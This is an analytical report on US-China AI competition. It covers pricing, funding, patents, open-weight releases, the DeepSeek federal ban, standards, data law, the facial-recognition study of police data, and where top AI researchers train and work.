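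In autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper that took the prices from the companies' lists. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To take in as much as Anthropic, DeepSeek would have to sell about five times as much text, and it would need the chips to generate it. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a company can earn at low prices as well as what it can train.

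Investors have for years put more money into AI companies in the United States than in China. Lundvall and Rikap cite figures showing that American AI start-ups received over $23.6 billion in 2020 and Chinese ones $9.9 billion. At the end of 2019, Microsoft, Google's parent and Amazon together held about $309 billion in liquid assets, more than five times what Alibaba and Tencent held. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, about $7.4 billion, was very large for a Chinese laboratory, though much of the money was its founder's own. OpenAI's March 2025 round was for up to $40 billion.

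Two smaller Chinese laboratories, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 while still losing money. They became answerable to public shareholders at a stage when American laboratories could still rely on private capital. DeepSeek is under less pressure to sell anything because its owner has the money to wait.

Little of this looks like a deliberate national choice to spend less. The venture fund and AI Plus suggest that Beijing wants its companies to have more money, and the listings suggest that the companies want more too.

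### AI and robots in the patent record

Patents are another record of company research, and they cover machines as well as software. In *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026) asked whether inventors in different countries develop AI and robots together or separately. They counted patent families, which are groups of patents that protect the same invention in several countries, so that each invention counted once. They searched a worldwide database by classification code and keyword, and found 257,680 families for AI itself, 50,733 for traditional robots and 7,626 for robots with AI built in. They then tracked all three groups yearly from 1980 to 2018 in China, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea.

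All three kinds of patent increased, and rising numbers alone say little, since any two things that grow will seem to move together. The test the economists used, for cointegration, is stricter. They fitted an equation of the form

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *e*

to each pair of series, for example with AI patents as *X* and AI-equipped robots as *Y*. The term *e* is what remains of *Y* after the equation has predicted it from *X*. If *e* keeps returning to its average, the two series share a long-run trend, like two hikers tied together by a rope who may wander but can't lose each other. If *e* drifts away and does not come back, the test finds no such link.

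When the economists sorted patents by the applicant's country, they found two links in China, one between AI and AI-equipped robots and one between AI-equipped and traditional robots. They found none in the United States, Europe or Japan, and a weaker one in South Korea, between AI and traditional robots. Guidetti and colleagues think this fits a familiar contrast, in which the Chinese state encourages technology giants to form partnerships with older industrial firms, while American giants push aside firms that fail to adapt.

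That is a reasonable guess, but they acknowledge that their results do not identify the causes. Beijing made robotics a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and promoted AI at about the same time. If officials rewarded patents in both fields, the two counts would rise together even if AI and robotics inventors had no contact. Lundvall and Rikap report that every Chinese province subsidised patenting and that the subsidies inflated the number of patents. Guidetti and colleagues scale their counts by total patenting, which should remove the effect of a general subsidy but not of one aimed at AI and robots.

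The American result is weaker still. Each series has only 39 yearly values, and most of the AI series changed abruptly around 2010, which can make a real link hard for this kind of test to detect. Among patents filed in the United States by applicants from any country, those for AI-equipped and traditional robots did move together. The paper also likens Japan's system to China's, although it found no more links for Japanese applicants than for American ones. The study gives some support to the claim that patenting in AI and in robotics was more closely linked in China than in the United States. It can't show whether the state caused this, and its data end before the period that matters most for language models.

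### Why a laboratory gives its weights away

Publishing a model's weights lets a laboratory gain users without having to run the model for them. If a laboratory in Beijing keeps its weights secret, it has to answer every user's questions on chips that it owns or rents, and a laboratory short of chips would soon have to turn customers away. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own chips or pay a cloud company to do so.

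A Chinese AI company also needs customers to trust it. A bank in Nairobi or Ohio may not want to send its documents to a server in China, especially one run by a company it has never heard of. If the company releases the model's weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines. Open models also help companies inside China. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin explain in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that Chinese law restricts transferring data across borders, which limits the use of ChatGPT, while a domestic open model lets a company process its data on its own servers. They also describe the open-source strategy as a response to American export controls on hardware and a way to reduce China's dependence on American software.

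Users adapt a released model by teaching it new languages, shrinking it to fit smaller computers or training it for one task, and some publish the results. The laboratory that made the model can learn from this work without paying for it. Developers who have built products around the model may also choose its next version, and Alibaba can sell them the cloud services to run it. The model's way of doing things may also become an informal standard among engineers elsewhere.

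Publicity is another reason to release models, particularly for a start-up with little to spend on advertising. Moonshot introduced its open-weight Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, the opening day of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the launch contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares.

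A laboratory that publishes a model's weights can no longer charge everyone who uses it, and any cloud company with cheaper chips may be able to offer the same model for less. Competitors can also study the design, and the developer can't take the model back if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Alibaba can bear the loss of revenue because it sells cloud services, and DeepSeek can because its founder is rich. The choice is harder for a start-up that depends on selling access. 80,000 Hours thinks openness is one reason Chinese laboratories earn so little.

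### Who holds models back

If this explanation is right, companies with plenty of customers should be the least willing to give their best models away. ByteDance, which has the most popular chatbot in China, fits this well. It has released some smaller models but keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published more models than almost anyone, but it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Baidu, by contrast, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead.

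American companies behave in much the same way. Meta published Llama in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI and had no cloud business to protect. OpenAI and Google give away small models and sell access to large ones. So the practice seems to depend more on a company's market position than on its nationality, which weakens the case for treating openness as part of a distinct Chinese system. That case would be stronger if a Chinese laboratory with a clear lead, many paying customers and enough chips still published its best model, but none has yet been in that position.

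The Chinese state does encourage openness. Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time since it began in 2018, and pledged China's commitment to open-source models and to AI as an "international public good". China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Lim and Wen write that the openness of Chinese models suits this message, "while not necessarily by geopolitical design". According to Zhu and colleagues, official support for open source has been growing since the mid-2000s, well before DeepSeek became famous. But Baidu and ByteDance chose to keep their models closed despite that support, so it can't be what decided whether companies released their models.

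### Use outside China

The usual evidence that Chinese models have spread abroad comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, cites Hugging Face research that found more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Google's models come second with 83,000. These counts show which models developers like to modify, but they are a poor measure of use, because one derivative may have a million users and another none. The ranking also omits closed models, which nobody can download, so it can't show whether Qwen is more popular than ChatGPT.

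Munga, who works on Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, finds that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. She attributes this to cost, access and the freedom to adapt the models, and warns against reading it as siding with China. Her example is Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. It could also handle speech, which matters where many people can't read.

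The Ugandan case also gives reason to doubt that a free model will become a standard, since a developer who can change from Qwen to Gemma between projects is not locked in. Cloud services and tools built around a model may make switching harder than the weights do, but Alibaba would have to win customers for those separately.

American companies also use Chinese models, and some sell access to them. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 through its cloud. Global Times, citing Z.ai, reported that in October 2026 Amazon made Z.ai's GLM-5.3 generally available on Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. It also cited a December 2025 Bloomberg report that a team at Meta used Qwen, alongside other models, to train a new system. Global Times has an interest in showing that the two countries need each other, and the Meta story relies on unnamed sources. But Amazon and Microsoft probably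 offered these models because they expected customers to want them.

### The exclusion of DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, already in force, that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of issue, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June.

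Mullin's main reason was that DeepSeek stores information on servers in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it from companies. He wrote that this could produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but a much weaker one to avoid a copy of the model running on an American server, which need not send anything to China. Mullin nonetheless included products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models. He also argued that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the evidence he cited was research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app, which is separate from the model's weights. CyberScoop points out that some of his privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

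The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek under the order. Agencies may ask for a waiver, and the secretary has to review the order every year. The order does not cover the civilian agencies' national security systems, but the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

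It may affect businesses beyond what its wording requires. Many federal contractors must now find out whether they or their subcontractors have used anything made with DeepSeek in their work for the government, and report it within three business days. A company with both public and private customers might find it simplest to drop DeepSeek altogether.

The October order names only DeepSeek, and the other Chinese laboratories have so far avoided similar restrictions. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. In October, Amazon put access to a Z.ai model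 on general sale.

Other governments had acted earlier, including South Korea, whose foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. In response to the American order, China's foreign ministry objected to what it calls the overuse of national security arguments. Publishing weights has done little to reassure governments that distrust China, though it can reassure companies that run the models on their own servers.

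### China's aims in AI standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, like the one for WiFi, that lets products from different makers work together. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three ways standards emerge, based on who is in charge. Committees of experts and companies can negotiate a standard, a government can impose one by law, or one company's solution can become so common that others have to follow it. A company whose technology becomes part of a standard may collect licence fees and already has products that comply.

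China learned from WiFi how hard it is to set technical standards. In 2003 Beijing planned to require that wireless devices sold in China use a domestic security standard called WAPI, which allowed more state control. Washington and others objected, and China gave way. WiFi became the norm in China too, though more sensitive institutions, such as government departments, still have to use WAPI. Zhu and colleagues think Beijing acted too late, when the market was already settling on WiFi. AI attracts Chinese policymakers partly because most of its standards don't exist yet. A 2018 government white paper described China as basically at the same starting line as other countries.

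To find out what Beijing wants, the three researchers started with five policy documents on AI standards, followed their references until they had 38, and coded the aims and methods in each. The most common aim, in 19 documents, was to take Chinese standards abroad, and 18 called for a larger role for companies and markets at home. The most common method, in 11, was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects and loans abroad. Some of these loans require the borrower to adopt Chinese technical standards.

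In 2017 the Chinese government picked Baidu to lead work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities and Tencent on medical imaging, as part of what officials call a national AI team. Each had to build a platform and open it to smaller firms and universities. Baidu has shared the resources of its platform, Apollo, with more than 240 universities, and people who once worked on it now hold leading positions at over 30 self-driving companies. Baidu then led the drafting of China's first two standards for driverless buses. Zhu and colleagues describe this as state-guided rather than state-run, because officials choose the leader and supply resources such as roads for testing, while the companies write much of the standards. They also warn that a chosen company could share less than it promised and become a monopoly with official backing.

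China has had less success with its standards abroad. Western members of international standards bodies have grown more sceptical of Chinese proposals, partly for political reasons and partly because of the proposals' quality. American restrictions on Huawei in 2019 led several of these bodies to limit the company's participation temporarily. China has signed many agreements on standards with Belt and Road countries, but these have had little practical effect. Weak basic research is another obstacle, because most of China's AI standards concern applications such as face recognition and driving, not the underlying models. The researchers expect China to concentrate on developing countries, and believe harsher American treatment of allies may give it an opening elsewhere.

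The US government has similar policies. The Biden administration published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in 2023, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for government support of open models because of their strategic value. Researchers at a Chinese government think tank have described American policy on standards as a "high-intensity government intervention model", much as Americans describe China's.

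Zhu and colleagues suggest that open models could spread Chinese standards abroad, which committees have failed to do. This is still mostly a hope, since the documents they studied go up to only 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and they call the reports that open models are spreading Chinese technology anecdotal. Companies from both countries are also contributing to shared rules for AI agents. In October 2026, a Linux Foundation body for such work accepted a project from OpenAI for communication between applications and models, and one from Alibaba for running agents in isolation from the rest of the computer.

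## Data: law, government records and training material

In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, told a session of the China Development Forum that if data were the petroleum of the AI age, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). In his book *AI Superpowers* (reviewed in Fortune, 2018), he argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery, when brilliant researchers mattered most, to an age of implementation, when competent engineers with a lot of data would win. China had more than 800 million internet users. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported that Lee thought China could overtake the United States in business uses of AI in as little as two years.

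Lee's argument suited the AI of its time. A program that recommends products or recognises faces learns from examples of that one task, and a company with many customers collects such examples in the course of business. But he wrongly thought that the age of discovery was over. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, after years of research on language models, and it had learned mostly from text that laboratories in any country could collect.

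Matt Sheehan's *Much Ado About Data* (MacroPolo, 2019) had already challenged the claim about volume by splitting "more data" into five dimensions and comparing China and the United States on each.

| Dimension | Meaning | Advantage in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many people the data cover | Mixed: Chinese apps grew faster at home, but Facebook had 2.3 billion users and WeChat 1.1 billion |
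| Depth | How much of each person's life they record | China, where people paid, ate and travelled through their phones |
| Quality | Accuracy and consistent storage | United States |
| Diversity | Range of languages and peoples | Mostly United States |
| Access | Use of data from public spaces | China, through street cameras |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective, and he measured few of them. His last point has held up best. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had already let DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero generate its own training data by simulation. Sheehan wrote that if such methods spread, user data would become less valuable, and chips and researchers more valuable. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, objected to comparing data to oil because data is not "a general-purpose resource". Payment records, for example, can't be used to train a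 self-driving car to detect cyclists.

China generated 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, about 27% of the world total, according to an official survey quoted by China IPR (2026), a blog on Chinese intellectual property. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Training and running AI used 199 exabytes, less than 0.4% of the amount generated that year.

### Chinese data law and the market for data

Chinese data law rests on the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law limits how organisations collect, use and store personal information and send it abroad, with stricter rules for sensitive information. Under the Data Security Law, officials rank data by its importance to the economy and national security, and companies must take special care with higher-ranked data.

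Beijing also wants companies to trade data. In 2020 it declared data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in October 2023 it set up the National Data Administration to develop the market, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). Policy guidelines from 2022 separate the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to manage products made from it, but do not settle who owns it, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The staff compare this to Chinese cities, where the state owns the land and leases it out. In their view, Beijing allowed companies to make money from data only once it had the legal means to monitor them.

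Companies can buy and sell data on official exchanges, the first of which opened in Guiyang in 2015. The share of data deals that go through these exchanges, or are merely registered there, rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024, but most companies still deal with each other directly. The largest exchanges each handled only 1 to 5 billion yuan in 2023, while estimates of the whole Chinese data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year.

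Buyers have good reason to be wary, since many of the listed datasets are duplicates or of poor quality, and 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. Private technology companies have little reason to sell because they see their data as a competitive advantage and, since the 2020 crackdown, have been reluctant to trust state-run exchanges. *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, also lists local protectionism as an obstacle.

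Since January 2024 accounting rules have allowed Chinese companies to list data as an asset on their balance sheets, and by the end of 2025, 136 listed companies had done so, for a total of 3.8 billion yuan. Some borrowers then sold securities nominally backed by data. Many of these borrowers were local government financing companies, which used the securities to get around Beijing's limits on local debt. In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new securities of this kind. Local officials had met a central target in a way that served their own budgets, as they had with data centres.

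More recently the government has begun producing data for AI directly. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that the datasets totalled 1,565 petabytes by the end of June, over 60% more than three months earlier. Officials probably could not have gathered that much new material in one quarter, so part of the increase may come from reclassifying existing collections. Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data, such as by marking what an image shows. In October a company called China National Data Group opened in Xiong'an, near Beijing, to develop data resources and support the country's AI plans, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

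### The American position

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Separate federal laws protect health records, credit files and children's data, and states such as California have added their own. On paper, a Chinese company therefore faces a stricter national privacy law than an American company does. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges Congress to set clear rules on how AI may be used to analyse Americans' personal data. The two countries differ more in what the state may do with the data, since some American cities have banned facial recognition that Chinese police use every day.

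The United States also has no equivalent of China's National Data Administration. Trivium China finds that American policymakers see data mainly as a matter of national security, while Beijing wants to draw economic value from it. The American government does share some records. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of policy up to May 2026 by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes the Genesis Mission, which opens federal scientific data to AI developers through agreements with a small group of established partners. In China, authorised companies can manage public data and sell access to it under official supervision.

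American developers get much of their other training material from their own platforms or pay for it. According to Jernite and colleagues, licences can cost from several million dollars to hundreds of millions a year. Developers who don't pay may be sued, as OpenAI and Microsoft were by *The New York Times* in December 2023. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not build a library from pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Such sums are much harder for small companies to afford, which is why Jernite and colleagues think the litigation favours rich developers.

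California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, though xAI is challenging the law in court. When Chinese developers register a chatbot, they have to describe its training data, including the sources, their legality and the proportion from abroad. Chinese laboratories therefore have to satisfy officials before release, whereas American ones may have to defend their use of data in court years later. Laboratories in both countries still train on most of the public web.

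### Police contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence that a state's data can speed up commercial AI comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether Chinese firms that gained access to police data went on to produce more software for private customers. Access could increase that output, because a firm can reuse police video, or the algorithm it trained on it, in a product for shops. Output could also fall, because the engineers who serve the police have less time for other customers.

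The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. In one contract, police in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. To count products, the economists used the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 entries by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into software for government, for commercial customers or for general use.

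The researchers could not see how much data each police force handed over, so they used surveillance cameras per person as a proxy. For each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, they divided the number of high-resolution cameras that government offices had already bought by the population. They classed a police contract as "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the median on this measure when the contract was awarded, and as "data-scarce" if it was below. Among firms whose first government contract came from the police, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

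The economists used a method called triple differences, which combines three comparisons. They compared each firm's output after its first contract with its output before, compared firms that had just won a contract with firms at the same date that had not yet won theirs, and then asked whether the increase was larger for data-rich contracts than for data-scarce ones. In simplified notation, they estimated

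*y* = *β*₂(*T*) + *β*₁(*T*) × *Data* + *α* + *γ* + *ε*

*y* is the total number of commercial products a firm has released so far, and *T* is the number of half-years before or after its first contract. *Data* is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. *α* accounts for anything that affected the whole industry at a given date, such as a new national policy, *γ* accounts for permanent differences between firms, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The main number of interest is *β*₁, the extra output associated with a data-rich contract.

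Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it. After a data-rich contract, it had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2% of what these firms had typically produced before their first contract. Firms with data-rich contracts also released about 2.9 more products for the government, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

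The estimate of about two products is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Eighteen months after the contract, the difference was only about 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero. The economists then tested other ways a data-rich contract might help a firm, and the result held in each test.

| Other explanation | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Better firms win data-rich contracts | Looked for differences in output before the contract and found none; allowed for firms' age, capital, funding and earlier software |
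| The contracts are worth more money | Allowed for the value of the contract |
| Places with many cameras are richer markets | Allowed for local income per head |
| The police ask for different work | Compared the wording of the contracts |
| A police contract impresses other customers | Looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract |
| Political connections | Left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, then contracts from a firm's home province |

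They also considered whether firms had simply learned to handle large amounts of data. Firms with data-rich contracts did write more software for storing and moving data, but allowing for this hardly changed the estimate. The data, or the algorithms trained on it, seem to have helped directly.

The economist Matilde Bombardini questioned the use of cameras per head in her comment on an earlier version, *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)* (Bombardini, 2021). She imagines 100,000 cameras in Harbin, which has 10.6 million people, and 50,000 in Daqing, which has 2.9 million. By the study's measure, a contract in Daqing is richer in data, though Harbin's cameras probably record more faces. Beraja and colleagues reply in the published version that seeing the same face many times makes training data good, and they got the same result with the total number of cameras.

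She also objects that police forces with many cameras might be better at choosing firms that are about to grow, which is harder to answer. The controls for age, funding and past output reduce this worry, but they can't account for promise that officials noticed in a meeting and no database recorded.

I think the result is credible for the firms and years it covers. The study compares Chinese firms with one another, so it cannot show how much of China's lead in facial recognition came from police data. The contracts end in 2019, and firms may be less free to reuse police video since the two laws of 2021. Bombardini asked whether the government restricted such reuse even then. She also pointed out that what benefited a few firms greatly harmed privacy and personal freedom.

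### Why language models are different

Facial-recognition firms need images of faces, and the Chinese police had more of them than anyone else. But training a language model first requires a vast amount of varied text, and the Chinese state has no comparable store of it. Qian argues that Chinese and American laboratories largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet, and cites a figure of about 1.1% for the Chinese share of web content.

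That figure was already circulating in 2025, when Hot Air's republished article *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) dated it to March of that year and put English at about 49%. Both numbers resemble, and probably come from, those of W3Techs, a company that surveys the languages websites use. W3Techs counts websites rather than pages, so a personal blog counts as much as an encyclopedia with a million pages. The Hot Air article also reports that Chinese makes up 5.2% and English 43.2% of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many laboratories use for training.

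English text is thus about eight times as plentiful as Chinese in the archive, not 45 times as the other figures would suggest. The larger Chinese share is the better guide to what a laboratory can train on, though it is still far below the English share. Neither figure measures how much people write in Chinese. Much of that writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Rednote, which block other companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Since 2025 a revised competition law has also prohibited companies from training products on data scraped from platforms. Tencent can train on public WeChat posts but DeepSeek can't, and no company can draw on the writing of all 1.4 billion people in China. American platforms also restrict access to their data, though their owners sometimes sell licences to it.

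More text would also help less than it once did, because a growing share of the work now comes after pre-training, a model's first pass over large text collections. This later stage, post-training, teaches the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, that post-training's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic together rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%.

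These are an outside firm's estimates for two American companies, and the last figures are projections. They describe spending on compute, which is only an indirect sign of where improvements come from. The companies' total compute has grown rapidly. If it grew about tenfold over the period, they would be using as much compute for pre-training as before, even at 7% of the total. The estimates support Qian's point that laboratories now put most of their additional effort into things other than web text, but they do not show that web text has stopped mattering.

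Post-training needs material that mostly has to be made for the purpose, such as problems with checkable answers, expert corrections of a model's reasoning, or simulated offices in which a model practises using software. Surveillance video and tax records are poor substitutes. Models can generate some of this material, and laboratories can obtain some by distillation from stronger models. Qian judges that China's post-training data industry is at a very early stage compared with the American one.

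At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, National Data Administration officials said that model companies now ask whether data are suitable, sufficient and of high quality, rather than whether they exist, according to 邱 (2026), *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, in *People's Daily*. The officials want labelling to move from simple tags towards expert work that records the steps of a process. The 140,000 data labellers in the pilot cities can help with this only if many of them are, or can work with, doctors, engineers and programmers.

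### What a state's data can speed up

Police data helped facial recognition because private firms could not collect it themselves, it closely matched the commercial task, and firms could reuse it or what they learned from it. Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite images may have similar effects. Governments needn't be authoritarian to provide either. Britain's National Health Service has signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services, and Beraja and colleagues cite research which found that American Landsat satellite maps led to more gold discoveries. Every prospector could use the Landsat maps, whereas a police contract benefits one firm and may discourage others from entering the market.

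China's advantage in these areas depends on how good its records are, and many of its hospitals and offices were slow to digitise. Traffic management is a more promising case because cities already collect the data and have given companies such as Alibaba access to it.

No government has a large archive of how hands grip tools, so the state has to pay to create such data for robots. Beijing, Shanghai and other places have opened state-funded centres where people train robots. The National Data Administration's draft *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) treats data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that acts in the physical world. China's many factories could supply a great deal of this data if their owners agreed to share it. No study has yet examined whether state-funded data helps robot makers as police video helped facial recognition.

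Government records can do little for general language models. They might help a company build a chatbot for a tax office or a court, but they are unlikely to improve a general model's mathematics or programming. Government campaigns to "clean" the internet may also reduce the variety of Chinese text available for training. China treats data differently from the United States, and this difference would probably outlast the chip shortage, but it gives Chinese laboratories little help in catching up with the best American models.

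## Where AI researchers train, work and move

More of the world's leading AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in any other country, and many of them now work for American employers. Laboratories in China and the United States therefore compete for many of the same people.

### Who counts as a top researcher

Most counts of "top" researchers start from one conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo drew random samples of papers from the 2019 and 2022 conferences and recorded where their authors had studied and worked, as its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains. The samples were small, with 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022. MacroPolo uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough sign of origin, so "Chinese-origin" below means someone with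 an undergraduate degree from China.

After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its work in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site where they submit papers.

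The larger sample reduces chance error but is no longer random, because it leaves out people with incomplete profiles. It also includes too many academics and too few people from industry, as Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out. Ma and Yang think this affects the trend for Europe but not for China or the United States. The imbalance still matters for frontier models, because someone who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the count.

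China does better under broader definitions. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites the data company Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* reports that a list of the top 100 scientists, compiled by a United Nations industrial agency's China office and a Shenzhen firm, places half of them in China. Another 20 are in the United States, and half of those are of Chinese descent (zhangxinyue (2025)). The compilers used high-impact papers and the firm's own scoring system. MacroPolo warned that citation-based studies usually give China a much larger share.

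NeurIPS authorship is the best of these measures for comparing countries over time, but writing a good paper is only part of what it takes to train a frontier model. The measure also leaves out the far larger workforce that installs and adapts AI. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that China's labour ministry puts the shortage of these workers at over five million.

### From first degree to employer

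The table gives Ma and Yang's main results. Their 2022 figures differ slightly from MacroPolo's, probably because they cover 3,153 authors from that year, while MacroPolo's cover 867.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 13% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

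*The Economist* analysed over 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found that a slightly smaller share, 51%, had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors were Chinese, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. Tsinghua University educated about 4% of all authors, compared with about 1% for MIT, the highest-ranked American university.

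Fewer studies cover the doctoral stage. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors in *The Economist*'s analysis continued their studies in China. An official at Tsinghua told the *Financial Times* that, by his or her estimate, about 20% of the university's graduates across all engineering subjects now apply for American doctoral programmes, compared with 50% before the pandemic (VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*). American computer science still depends heavily on students from abroad. In 2024, 61% of those who received a doctorate in the subject had taken their first degree outside the United States, with China the largest source (*Beyond Ethics* (2025)).

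About half of China's gain at the last stage, employment, came from a larger number of Chinese graduates, and the rest came from their greater tendency to stay. Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from about 26% of all tracked authors in 2022 to about 40% in 2025. If only 57% of Chinese-origin researchers had stayed in China in 2025, as in 2022, that share would have been about 33%. Chinese-origin researchers working abroad fell only slightly, from about 20% of all authors to 18%.

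The United States employs many of the researchers who leave China. Qian estimates that Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7% of top researchers working in the United States in 2025, and *The Economist* puts the share at about 35%. MacroPolo put it at 27% in 2019. According to Hindustan Times figures, 34% of the top researchers working in the United States in 2025 earned their first degree in that country, so at least as many came from Chinese universities as from American ones.

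The share of researchers who come from China or trained there varies widely between laboratories. 凤凰网 reports that half of the original staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list, and that 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a degree from a Chinese university.

Ma and Yang also found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people were working, regardless of when they moved, although EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes it as a comparison of moves in each direction in 2025. The ratio also leaves out Chinese researchers who went home, so it is not evidence that few return.

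### The 100 researchers of 2019

Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

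Because the study covered only 100 people, chance alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 79% to 92%. That is consistent with the earlier finding that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years (CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*). Years of political tension do not seem to have driven out many of those already settled there. The study classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as working at an American institution.

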